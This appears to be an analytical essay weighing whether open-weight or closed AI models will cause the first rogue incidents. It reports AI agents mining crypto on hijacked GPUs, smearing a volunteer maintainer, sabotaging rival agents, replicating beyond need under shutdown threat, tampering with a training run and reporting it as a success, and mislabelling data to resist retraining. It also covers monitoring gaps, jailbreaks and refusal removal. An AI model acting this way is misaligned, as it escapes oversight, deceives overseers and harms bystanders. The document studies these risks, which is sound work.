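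The model was probably ROME or an early version of it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* both attribute the incident to ROME, which The Block describes as an open-source model with 30 billion parameters. The passage about the firewall in *Let It Flow* also refers repeatedly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and this points to the model the team was training. This is not certain, because *Let It Flow* says only "the agent" and the team was also collecting example runs from other models, including Alibaba's open Qwen3-Coder and the closed Claude, to train ROME on.

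If that is right, the earliest of the nine incidents involved a fairly small open-weight model. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and the team revised it in January 2026, so the incident happened no later than the first of Anthropic's and probably before it. Someone who predicted that open-weight models would come first could cite this list as support.

Even if this case won the bet for the open-first view, almost none of the reasons for making that bet applied. The open-first view expects trouble where strangers run a published model and nobody is watching. Here the developer was running its own model, before release, on a commercial cloud whose firewall detected the behaviour. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also involved developers working with their own models. The case is good evidence that models from companies that publish their weights can also act against their developers'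 wishes, and that a model doesn't have to be anywhere near the frontier to do so. It is poor evidence about self-hosting, although a hobbyist training the same agent on rented machines, without a security team, might have had no warning until an unusually large bill arrived.

The second candidate is the only one of the nine to come from everyday use. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published an article attacking his character. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. OpenClaw also works with closed models, so its use doesn't show whether the agent's model was open-weight.

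The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account in The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator claimed to have set the agent up as a social experiment with very little supervision, and said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it was published. They said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They did not name the models, and the AI Incident Database lists the system as an "unknown large language model". The use of providers suggests that at least some of the models ran on company servers, but providers serve open-weight models as well as closed ones, so the case can't be classified as either.

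It is also not certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the chance that it did at 75%, the chance that an operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a person was pretending to be an AI at 5%. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and it produced long articles too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. But nobody outside has seen the operator's logs, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. By their own account, their only response to the complaints was to tell it to act more professionally. If the rest of the account is true, that mild disapproval is probably enough to make this a rogue incident.

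The case is relevant to the open-first view whether the models were open or closed. The operator was careless and no provider saw all of the activity, two of the conditions that are supposed to make open-weight models dangerous. If the models were closed, switching between accounts was enough to recreate those conditions.

The last candidate, the July operation against Taiwanese government agencies, fails on both counts. The first accounts of this case, in which 2,500 personnel records were stolen, fit either misuse or a rogue incident. Dream, an Israeli security company, described the campaign in August without naming the government, and Taiwan identified itself as a target the next day (Al-Monitor, 2026). The attackers' tool looked strikingly independent. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* account in which eight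 agents mapped 21 government systems over four days and changed tactics by themselves whenever they were blocked.

However, people were directing the agents, so this was misuse. Taiwan's digital ministry found that the hackers combined manual work with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Ynetnews. There is also no good evidence that the model's weights were open. TechRadar points out that Dream did not identify the model, and that Dream's report contradicts itself on whether the attackers managed to install back doors. Headlines about an "open source" attack refer to the agent software.

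Moonshot AI's agents, which also escaped containment, might be a better candidate than either of these if they turn out to have been running on one of the company's open Kimi models.

### Why closed models dominate the list

Of the nine incidents, seven involved closed models, one probably involved an open-weight model, and one could have involved either. This count appears to support the frontier-first view, but there are several reasons not to take it at face value, and they don't all have the same implications.

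Five of the seven incidents probably trace back to one company's test environments, so the seven are not independent evidence. Anthropic says that one outside partner built all the tests in which its incidents occurred, and Transformer identifies the company involved in the disclosed Anthropic and OpenAI cases as Irregular. If Irregular had checked its network settings, the list would contain two incidents with closed models, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

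All seven incidents also happened while somebody was testing a model's hacking ability without the safeguards that customers get. Frontier developers do this on a huge scale, whereas few people who run models at home have either the money or a reason to set thousands of agents to work on breaking into computers. Frontier companies therefore create dangerous conditions more often, which supports the frontier-first view. But this difference also means that the list can't show whether a closed model is likelier to misbehave than an open one in the same position.

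The record also depends on who looks for incidents. Anthropic found its four by searching transcripts it had kept, and it missed one on the first search. An ordinary user running an agent on a rented server may not keep transcripts for long and has no particular reason to read them. If the agent broke into a company, the user would have a good reason to keep quiet, because some of what the agents did in these incidents would probably be a crime if a person did it.

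Companies have mixed incentives to publicise incidents. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful. If so, frontier companies may be readier to publicise a frightening incident than other firms would be to publicise a failure. But disclosure also exposes companies to regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits, and METR admits that it considered, when writing its report, that a harsh one might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, including which models and safeguards were involved. For now, developers mostly decide how much others learn. It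 is hard to say whether these pressures make the public count of closed-model incidents too high or too low.

The effect of searching is easier to estimate. Seven of the known incidents involved closed models and one involved an open model. For both kinds to have caused equally many incidents, a closed-model incident would have to be seven times as likely to become public. That is plausible, since four of the seven surfaced only because a company searched its archives.

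A fairer comparison would use only the incidents that somebody outside the developer or tester noticed, because a self-hosted agent could be caught that way too. Three of the nine clearly qualify: Hugging Face, the malicious code from the UK institute's test, and the attack on Shambaugh. ROME is a borderline case, since a cloud firewall might also catch an agent on rented servers. Two of the three involved closed models, and the model behind the other is unknown. Three incidents are far too few to show which kind of model causes more of them. So the list is lopsided largely because companies read their own logs and because one testing firm made a mistake.

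The evidence now leaves no doubt that closed frontier models cause rogue incidents and that their developers can fail to notice for weeks or months. There is no equally solid case of an open-weight model doing the same on a machine run by someone unconnected to its developer. The claim that such cases are common therefore rests on an argument about unobserved incidents, which needs some independent check.

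### What hidden incidents would leave behind

Victims can provide such a check. An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer leaves evidence there, whoever runs the model and whether or not that person keeps logs. The known incidents suggest what to look for:

- **Credentials in unexpected use.** Hugging Face could tell which of its credentials an attacker had taken, and this later connected the break-in with OpenAI.
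- **Things left in public places.** Mythos 5's package was on PyPI for anyone to install, and the agent in the UK test left code and invented people on GitHub. OpenAI's agents stored files in an outside company's account.
- **Computing power that nobody ordered.** ROME's mining used up processors and produced recognisable traffic. A cloud company would see the same pattern on a customer's rented machines, even if the customer did not.
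- **An inhuman working day.** MJ Rathbun's 59 hours without a break are an example, and so are the more than 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded.
- **A crime without a criminal's motive.** OpenAI's agents took material that might help them with a test. A thief who copies test data and never sells it or demands a ransom is at least suspicious.

None of these signs is conclusive. A criminal can leave an automated attack running overnight, and a person may steal data for reasons the victim never learns. Taiwan's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell a rogue AI from an attack that people control, since a hacking campaign can switch tactics without human help and still have people in charge of it.

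These traces usually wouldn't identify the model either. Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions and the name of an OpenAI server, and might eventually have worked out the rest, but it learned what had attacked it when OpenAI got in touch. Shambaugh had the agent's posts, its configuration and a statement from its operator, and still doesn't know which models wrote the article. With a self-hosted agent, there is no company to contact the victim. Unseen open-weight incidents would therefore tend to be classified as cases of unknown origin or as ordinary cybercrime, which is a much larger category. A useful search would start in those two categories, with intrusions that look like the work of an agent and from which nobody seems to have profited.

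An agent that copied itself would be easier to identify, because it would have to bring its weights along or download them. At one byte per parameter, a model of ROME's size takes up about 30 gigabytes, which would stand out on a machine that isn't supposed to run one. Investigators could compare the file with the published weights and often identify the exact model. If copies were spreading widely, many victims would have the same file and someone would probably find it before long, so a lack of reports from victims would be decent evidence that this isn't happening on a large scale.

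A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that small incidents haven't happened. Some would have no outside victim, such as an agent using its owner's credit card to rent a second server, or disabling a restriction its owner had set in order to finish a job. The owner might never find out, or might blame a bug. Others would affect a stranger too slightly for him to investigate. Many small open-weight incidents could therefore have gone unreported, but the larger the supposed harm, the less plausibly missing logs explain the lack of reports.

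The known delays also limit what anyone can infer from a few months without reported incidents. The dates in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* and the *Financial Times* together imply that Taiwan's security institute began issuing warnings on 20 July about an attack that had started at the beginning of that month. By the time of the first warnings, the attackers had compromised at least 85 accounts. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, even though it had every transcript. A subsection on training data described ROME's mining in December or January, and Axios covered it in March. An open-weight incident from the second half of 2026, with no developer searching for it, could easily stay unreported until well into 2027.

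## What monitoring by a provider prevents, detects and stops

The open-first view depends heavily on the claim that nobody is watching a self-hosted model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes a strong version of this claim, that when a user runs an open model on hardware they control, neither the developer nor any other third party can monitor or prevent dangerous misuse. A provider prevents some actions, detects others, and can cut off an agent or its user once it knows there is a problem. The claim combines these functions, but self-hosting doesn't remove them all to the same extent.

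| Function | What a provider has | What a self-hosting user loses | What the user could rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing an action | Refusals trained into the model, and separate filters on requests and answers | The filters, and every later improvement to them | Other filters, and limits on what the agent can reach |
| Detecting it | Logs from many customers, automated review, investigators | An outsider who reads the logs and can compare customers | Logs and alerts for their own agents |
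| Stopping it | Power to close accounts or withdraw the model | Anyone else who can switch the agent off | An off switch for the copies they control |

The controls that a user of an open-weight model could rebuild matter more for rogue incidents than for misuse, because a criminal doesn't want to restrict himself. But someone whose agent might attack a stranger usually wants to know about it, and recording an agent's commands or keeping passwords away from it is ordinary system administration. Many users won't bother, but neither will many users of closed models, who also decide what their agents can reach. Anthropic has no say, for example, when a customer gives a Claude agent the password to their company's email.

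### Refusals and filters

A downloaded model can still refuse requests, but it lacks the filters that run on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters called classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if the request or the answer looks like dangerous hacking work. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them is likely to get help only with those requests.

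The best public evidence on how such measures perform is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The results on prevention are mixed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards handled the rest of his work less consistently. Filters blocked every exchange about a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Because of the filters, a researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and that help was limited.

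A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, and refusals and filters did little to stop it. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled because each one looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception was visible only to someone who could see the whole operation.

These were all cases of misuse, and it isn't clear how well the same measures would work against an agent that went rogue while working for an honest customer. The hacking filters might well catch an agent that started breaking into computers, since they check the model's output as well as the user's requests. They would be much less likely to flag one writing an insulting article about a volunteer programmer. The known incidents can't settle the question, because the seven with closed models happened with customer safeguards switched off and the one from everyday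 use involved no hacking.

### How far the cases had got

Anthropic's threat report is more informative about detection, because it often records what the users had achieved before the company banned them.

| Who used Claude | For what | How far it had got before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| An operator tied to the surveillance firm S2T | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A pilot, with no sign of later stages being used on real targets |
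| A French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, with few signs of real readers |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing, which apparently failed |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Breaking into European political organisations | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Theft and extortion | More than a terabyte taken from one company alone |
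| The dating-app studio | Deceiving users | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | A national phone-surveillance system | Deployed |

Anthropic did best where users had a lot to write or build before they could do harm. A propaganda campaign needs invented people, websites and months of articles, and all of this passes through the provider first. Hacking leaves much less time. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a review flags an account for an investigator to look at the following week, the investigator will be able to describe such a break-in well but will be too late to prevent it.

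A rogue agent is likely to resemble the hackers in this respect, because it may take its first unapproved step in the middle of an ordinary job, with no planning documents to find beforehand. Its operator also lacks most of the features that make a criminal easy to spot, such as a false identity or a history of forbidden requests. Anthropic's search of its old test records shows that a provider can find rogue behaviour when it looks for it, but that search came after the harm.

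The share of misuse that a provider catches is hard to estimate. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it could not include any it missed. It also relied on outside leads. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped it off to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on the lead that exposed another in Kenya. The report shows that provider monitoring catches some serious operations that outsiders might never have noticed, though often late.

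A self-hosting user can log everything their own agent does, and may understand the logs better than an outsider would. But they can't compare activity across many customers, as a provider can. Anthropic once reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar review for rogue behaviour would let a provider notice that the same odd thing had happened to forty customers, each of whom had assumed it was a bug.

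### Closing accounts

A ban stops a user only for as long as the provider can keep them out. After Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, the operator returned within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts.

Bans should work better against rogue agents than these cases suggest. The operators who came back wanted the work to continue, but an honest customer who learns that their agent has been attacking people has no reason to open a new account for it. This doesn't apply to an agent that can obtain access for itself, which is one of the abilities self-replication would require.

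A provider's ban has no effect on a model that runs elsewhere. The surveillance system in Mali, which a consultant designed to cover all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards, runs on local models on the premises. Anthropic could stop the consultant from using Claude to write code, but says this did not disrupt the system. A Chinese military researcher who was writing software for suppressing air defences had also connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic knows about both projects because their builders also used Claude, and would have seen neither if they had written the software with a self-hosted model too.

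### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A provider can also withdraw a model from everybody, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers.

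The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after it went offline. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

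The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic complied but objected that this was a narrow finding and no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. While the models were off, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. When Fable 5 came back, every customer had to use it with the new classifier.

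Nobody could have done the same to an open-weight model. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor. But if it is right, the order removed a capability from the closed model while people who had downloaded Kimi kept it. Even if Moonshot published a safer version, users would not have to install it.

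Developers of open models can forbid certain uses in their licences, but these terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to focus on building in safeguards beforehand and warning users.

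The June order is good evidence that central withdrawal works quickly, even against the provider's wishes. It is weaker evidence that anyone would use it in time against a rogue agent, because officials were concerned about misuse and had a specific report to act on. OpenAI's staff could have switched off their hacking test in late June, when they found the agents' message board, but they let it continue.

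### Monitored open models and unmonitored closed ones

Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop an agent running inside the company. A frontier agent in its developer's own tests can be more like a self-hosted agent than a paying customer's agent, at least in terms of prevention and to some extent detection, but the developer can still stop it.

Open-weight models often have a provider too, which can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts as Anthropic can. The share of open-weight use that goes through a provider is important to the dispute, but good figures are hard to find. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download by a hosting company may serve thousands of customers, while a hobbyist may download a model and never run it. The downloaded models also vary widely in size. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face had more than 200,000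 text-generation models in July 2025, and that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others.

The strongest open-weight models need large servers, so an occasional user will usually find it cheaper to pay a hosting company for each request. Small models run on a good home computer. Hosted use is therefore probably most common for the models that could do the most damage, although a company or a government can afford to run them on its own servers.

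Hosts may or may not look at what passes through their servers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed users' conversations with the companies' own models into Claude to produce training data. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusations deserve some caution, but if they are true, all three had records that a safety team could have searched. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. If an agent had gone rogue on that service, the incident could have been attributed to an open-weight model when a closed model was responsible.

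A host can act only on its own service, so it can't withdraw the model from other hosts, whose standards differ. The virologists' platform, for example, sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would have refused them.

### Who else can see a self-hosted agent

The claim that no third party can monitor self-hosted models is too strong, because a model has to run somewhere and a rogue agent has to act on something. Several other parties see part of what happens:

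- **Cloud companies** see how much computing power a customer uses and where the traffic goes. This is how the mining by Alibaba's agent came to light. They can also switch off the machine, so an agent on a rented server has something close to a provider for the purpose of stopping it.
- **Internet providers** see connections and volumes of traffic, but encryption usually hides the content. They can cut off a customer, though they would rarely know that an AI was involved.
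- **Weight repositories** see which models people publish and download. They don't see what happens afterwards.
- **Victims and security companies** see the effects, and can repair the damage or block the attack.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel found thousands of versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hugging Face can find such files and take them down, but that would not affect the copies people already had.

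Victims and security companies are probably the most useful of these observers. One of the most capable groups in Anthropic's threat report, a Russian espionage operation, attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Microsoft's security researchers published a description of the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. They didn't need access to the attackers' conversations with Claude to study the attack, so they could also have studied it if the attackers had used a self-hosted model.

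As the Taiwan case showed, though, outsiders are much better at noticing an attack than at telling whether anybody ordered it. They may never notice an agent that runs on a home computer and harms only its owner.

### More incidents, or longer ones

Without a provider, no one can stop a published model centrally by withdrawing every copy or forcing a correction on all its users. Some prevention and detection remain, because the model still refuses some requests, the operator can add filters and logs, and outsiders notice some of what gets through.

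Monitoring by a provider affects how long incidents last more than how often they begin. An agent usually goes rogue because of how the model behaves, what its task rewards and what its operator has let it reach, and none of these depends directly on whether a company is keeping logs. A self-hosted agent that has gone rogue can continue until its operator notices or somebody outside blocks it. That may take no longer than it would with a provider if the operator is attentive, but it could take months if the operator has set up the agent and forgotten about it. If the agent has copied itself to machines the operator doesn't control, even an attentive operator may be unable to end the incident.

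The lack of a provider could also make incidents more frequent in two ways. First, some hacking that a filter would have blocked will go ahead. Second, when a provider discovers a failure, it can correct it for all its customers, as Anthropic did with its classifier, whereas each self-hosting user has to hear about the problem and fix it separately. The same failure can therefore recur on thousands of machines long after someone has found the solution. This affects the total number of incidents more than it affects which kind of model causes the first one.

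The lack of provider monitoring is therefore better evidence that an open-weight incident would be hard to end than that one will come first. Without that monitoring, more attempts will go unstopped until it is too late, although operators, cloud companies and victims will still stop some in time. The view that open-weight models will produce the first incidents also depends on those models attempting unapproved actions at least about as often as closed models do, or running in large enough numbers to make up for a lower rate.

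## Whether open models are more inclined to misbehave

A model's propensity is how often it attempts an unapproved action when it has the chance, whether or not the attempt would succeed. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found two models with the same ability but opposite propensities. They put each model in charge of an overloaded online service, which it could relieve by starting more copies of itself. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 both started copies in all ten trials, but Qwen started more than the job needed every time and Claude never did.

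A model's lack of ability can also hide its inclination to misbehave. In the same experiment, Meta's small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B decided to add a copy in all ten trials but never managed to start one. A count of completed actions alone would miss this. Because open-weight models are less capable than frontier models, such a count would tend to make them look better behaved than they are.

Harm that an operator orders is misuse rather than a rogue incident. Most of the evidence that open models are less safe concerns what they will do for a malicious operator.

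### Removing refusals

People can remove refusals from published weights by fine-tuning or by abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and deletes it. CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, therefore presents the refusal results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) only as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Losing refusals matters because developers of open models have fewer other safeguards, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes.

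Some developers of open models also build in fewer refusals to start with. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays TechCrunch's account, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for its model.

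CAISI's results for the same model are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits with no malicious purpose stated, so whether it appears to refuse nothing depends heavily on how the request is worded. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested and less often than the other Chinese ones.

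Filters also account for part of the gap in CAISI's tests. CAISI tested the American models with their public safeguards, including classifiers where the developer had set them up, while it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights. That is the right comparison for somebody choosing a model to help with an attack, but a poor way to measure how the models themselves are inclined to behave.

Developers of closed models don't consistently invest more in safeguards than developers of open models, either. The Next Web also reports that the testing group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls.

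These refusal results are good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about rogue behaviour. Refusal tests give a model a request it should turn down, whereas a rogue agent has usually been given an acceptable request and pursued it by unacceptable means. A model without refusals may be more willing to use such means, because less of its training discourages harmful steps. That is plausible, but CAISI and SaferAI tested only what the model would do when asked to do something harmful.

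### Retraining with unintended results

Retraining can also make a model worse in ways its operator never wanted, which comes much closer to supporting the open-first view. In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment and reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly. In the usual example, a model that learns to write insecure code becomes deceptive about unrelated things.

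In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory fine-tuned four newer open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on wrong answers in mathematics, coding and medicine. They took each model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then measured dishonesty by checking whether the model contradicted that answer under pressure. All four became more dishonest, including on subjects unrelated to the new training. Subtle errors often increased dishonesty about as much as severe ones, so an operator who checks training data only for obvious mistakes could miss harmful ones.

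Liu and colleagues found that when wrong medical answers made up just 1% of an otherwise clean training set, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and about 24 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. Dishonesty fell as the data got cleaner, but even the smallest amount of bad data they tried increased it substantially. Training models on conversations rated highly by simulated users with biased preferences also made them more dishonest, even though no one had added wrong answers on purpose.

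This is better evidence for the open-first view than removed refusals are, because a well-meaning operator could cause the damage by accident. For example, a clinic might fine-tune an open model on its own records, a few of which contain mistakes, and end up with an assistant that is less honest about everything. But the experiment measured false statements, not unapproved actions. A model that lies about its work would make a rogue incident harder to notice, but it might never start one.

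Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned only open models in this experiment, so it can't show that closed ones would be less affected by the same fine-tuning. Open and closed models more likely differ in who retrains them and whether anybody tests the result. A frontier developer normally evaluates a new version before selling it, while somebody who adapts a downloaded model may check only that it does the new job. This suggests that open models vary more than closed ones. The version a developer publishes may behave about as well as a closed model, while some of the thousands of versions other people make from it may behave much worse.

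### Persistence at the frontier

Frontier models may be more inclined to misbehave than open models because their developers train them hardest to finish long tasks. A model that has learned to get around obstacles will sometimes get around one that people put there deliberately. The research model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack fits this description, since OpenAI had trained it to be persistent.

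Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which persistence led to sabotage. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program, which ran on a shared machine, in another programming language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

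All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some of the malware replicated itself. Anthropic doesn't describe any agent copying its own model, so this was not the kind of self-replication that would let an AI survive a shutdown. But nobody had asked for the sabotage, and Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

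More capable models behaved better in some ways and worse in others. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest or never settled. The agents that made peace often cleaned up their malicious code, left notes apologising for it and asked for a human to step in. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. Anthropic interprets this to mean that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly without necessarily being better at cooperating. On a live system, an hour's lockout might do serious damage even if the agent later apologised.

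The experiment shows that closed models will attack other agents when their tasks conflict, without prompting from an operator. It included no open-weight models, so it can't show that they would have behaved better. Persistence isn't limited to frontier models either. Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.2 "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks", and ROME, probably the agent that mined cryptocurrency at Alibaba, was also being trained to complete programming tasks over many steps.

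Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 behaves better than models from other developers, though as its developer Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion. It also concedes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggests it is aware of crossing a line when it does so. Anthropic says it does not believe the earlier Mythos Preview has dangerous coherent goals of its own. If both judgements are right, the typical rogue act at the frontier comes from pursuing an assigned task too aggressively, and any developer that trains agents to complete tasks could produce the same problem.

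### The same tests for open and closed models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and about a dozen closed ones. They put each model through simulated jobs twenty times, giving it a chance to do something harmful. The totals below combine the results for each group.

| Simulated job | What counted as misbehaviour | Who wanted it | Closed models | DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 |
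|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an experiment at an AI company | Blocking or altering the experiment without permission | Only the model | 81 of 200 runs | 19 of 40 runs |
| Assisting a safety team | Sending confidential information outside the company | Only the model | 8 of 220 runs | 1 of 40 runs |
| Helping a founder close his start-up | Altering records that could expose the founder's misconduct | The user | 82 of 220 runs | 37 of 40 runs |

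The open models did much worse in the fraud scenario, where the user wanted the harmful act. Where misbehaving meant acting against the wishes of the people in charge, the two groups did about the same. This would make sense if open developers train their models less thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, and if that training has little effect on whether a model oversteps on its own.

The totals are only a rough guide. Lynch and colleagues say that twenty runs per model are too few for a ranking, and they developed the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models, mostly closed ones. A scenario developed against DeepSeek V4 might have produced more sabotage from that model. This bias should have made the closed models look worse in the fraud scenario, so the open models' high rate there is more convincing.

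Individual closed models also differed from one another far more than the two groups did, so which model is used is a much better guide to the risk of sabotage than whether its weights are public. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one case it replaced a file so that a training run it objected to would have no effect, then reported the run as a success. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in only two runs. Of the open models, Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, by making a backup that it didn't mention, and DeepSeek V4 never did.

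Much of this unapproved behaviour came from moral scruples. Gemini objected to the training run because it believed the change would stop another model from withdrawing its consent to further training. In a separate test, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and told them that a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse in this way. Five Claude models gave the wrong label between 62% and 86% of the time, compared with 12% for DeepSeek V4, 14% for Kimi K2.6 and 11% for GPT-5.5. The choice of transcripts made the temptation to mislabel especially strong for Claude. Even so, the result suggests that an operator who trains the scruples out of an open model might make it less likely to defy him but much more dangerous to everybody else.

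The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on deception is no more conclusive. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier tests in which most models said things they didn't believe when under pressure. Honesty differed widely between model families, even among models of similar size and accuracy, and neither larger size nor stronger reasoning reliably improved it. Several closed models were notably good at sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below their ability. But the testers had told the models what score to aim for, so the test measured whether they could hide their ability rather than whether they would choose to.

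### Copies nobody needed

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring an inclination to self-replicate. They tested 21 models (some counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning) on a cluster of machines where each agent could start more copies of itself. In one scenario, rising demand overloaded the agent's service. In the other, the agent had to keep its service running while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies to free up resources. The researchers didn't tell the agents to replicate, and recorded how often each one made more copies than it needed.

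More than half of the models misbehaved at least once in each scenario. Under heavy demand, 11 of the 15 open-weight models and 3 of the 6 closed ones did so. Under the threat of termination, 5 of the 15 open-weight models and all 6 closed ones did. On average, too, open-weight models misbehaved more under heavy demand, and closed models misbehaved more under the threat of termination.

| Share of trials with too many copies | Open-weight models | Closed models |
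|---|---|---|
| Heavy demand, all models | 41% | 17% |
| Heavy demand, only models that started a copy in every trial | 78% | 8% |
| Termination threat, all models | 19% | 63% |
| Termination threat, only models that started a copy in every trial | 60% | 67% |

The rows restricted to models that always started a copy are a rough way of holding capability equal, since a model that doesn't start a copy may be unable to or may have declined to. In those rows, the open models look far more reckless under heavy demand, and most of their apparent advantage under threat disappears, because it came largely from weaker models that failed to start copies or to make enough of them.

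It also leaves very few models. Under heavy demand, four of the five remaining open entries come from Alibaba and three of the five closed ones from Anthropic, so the gap may reflect a difference between those two companies. DeepSeek-V3, the other open model, overshot in 10% of trials, as often as GPT-4o. Under threat, only three open and three closed entries remain.

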